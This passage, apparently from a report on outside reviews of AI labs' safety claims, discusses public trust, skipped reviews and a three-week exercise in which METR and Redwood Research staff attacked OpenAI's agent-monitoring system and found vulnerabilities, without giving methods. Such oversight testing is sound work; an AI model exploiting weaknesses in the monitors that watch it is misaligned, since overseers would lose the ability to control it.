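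xAI does not seem to have published an outside review detailed enough to compare with these. That could mean that it has commissioned none or has kept them private, so its absence from the record should not count as a clean one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both let outsiders publish damaging findings about an important safeguard. In October 2026, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR publicly reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had reported a similar result at Anthropic in March.

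Other reviews never took place. Semafor reported that Anthropic decided not to submit a model to a British institute, so there were no findings to redact. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, had the power to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not used it. He thought it should do so next time. METR later reviewed two sections of the report, but only weeks after it was published.

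### What the cases leave out

Nobody measured trust in Anthropic or OpenAI before and after any of these publications. Byrne's letter shows that one influential reader became more concerned, and Mowshowitz's article shows that another gave Anthropic credit, but neither shows how common those reactions were. People who write about a METR review are unusual because they have read it. The much larger group who saw only a headline, or nothing, left no record of what they concluded.

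Even a survey taken before and after the November assessment would have been hard to interpret. The public learned on the same day that Anthropic's research had sped up, that METR had found its August wording too reassuring, and that most of the best evidence was missing. Any of these could have caused a fall in trust. It is also impossible to observe how readers would have reacted if nothing had been cut from the assessment, or if there had been no assessment.

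The sample is also badly skewed, because almost every case involves METR and most involve Anthropic. Anthropic appears so often because it gave METR unusual access and let it describe what was missing. A lab that allowed neither would have no embarrassing redactions to explain and might look better to a casual reader. This section also omits any review that a lab commissioned, disliked and kept entirely secret, which may be the kind of case that would damage trust most if it came out.
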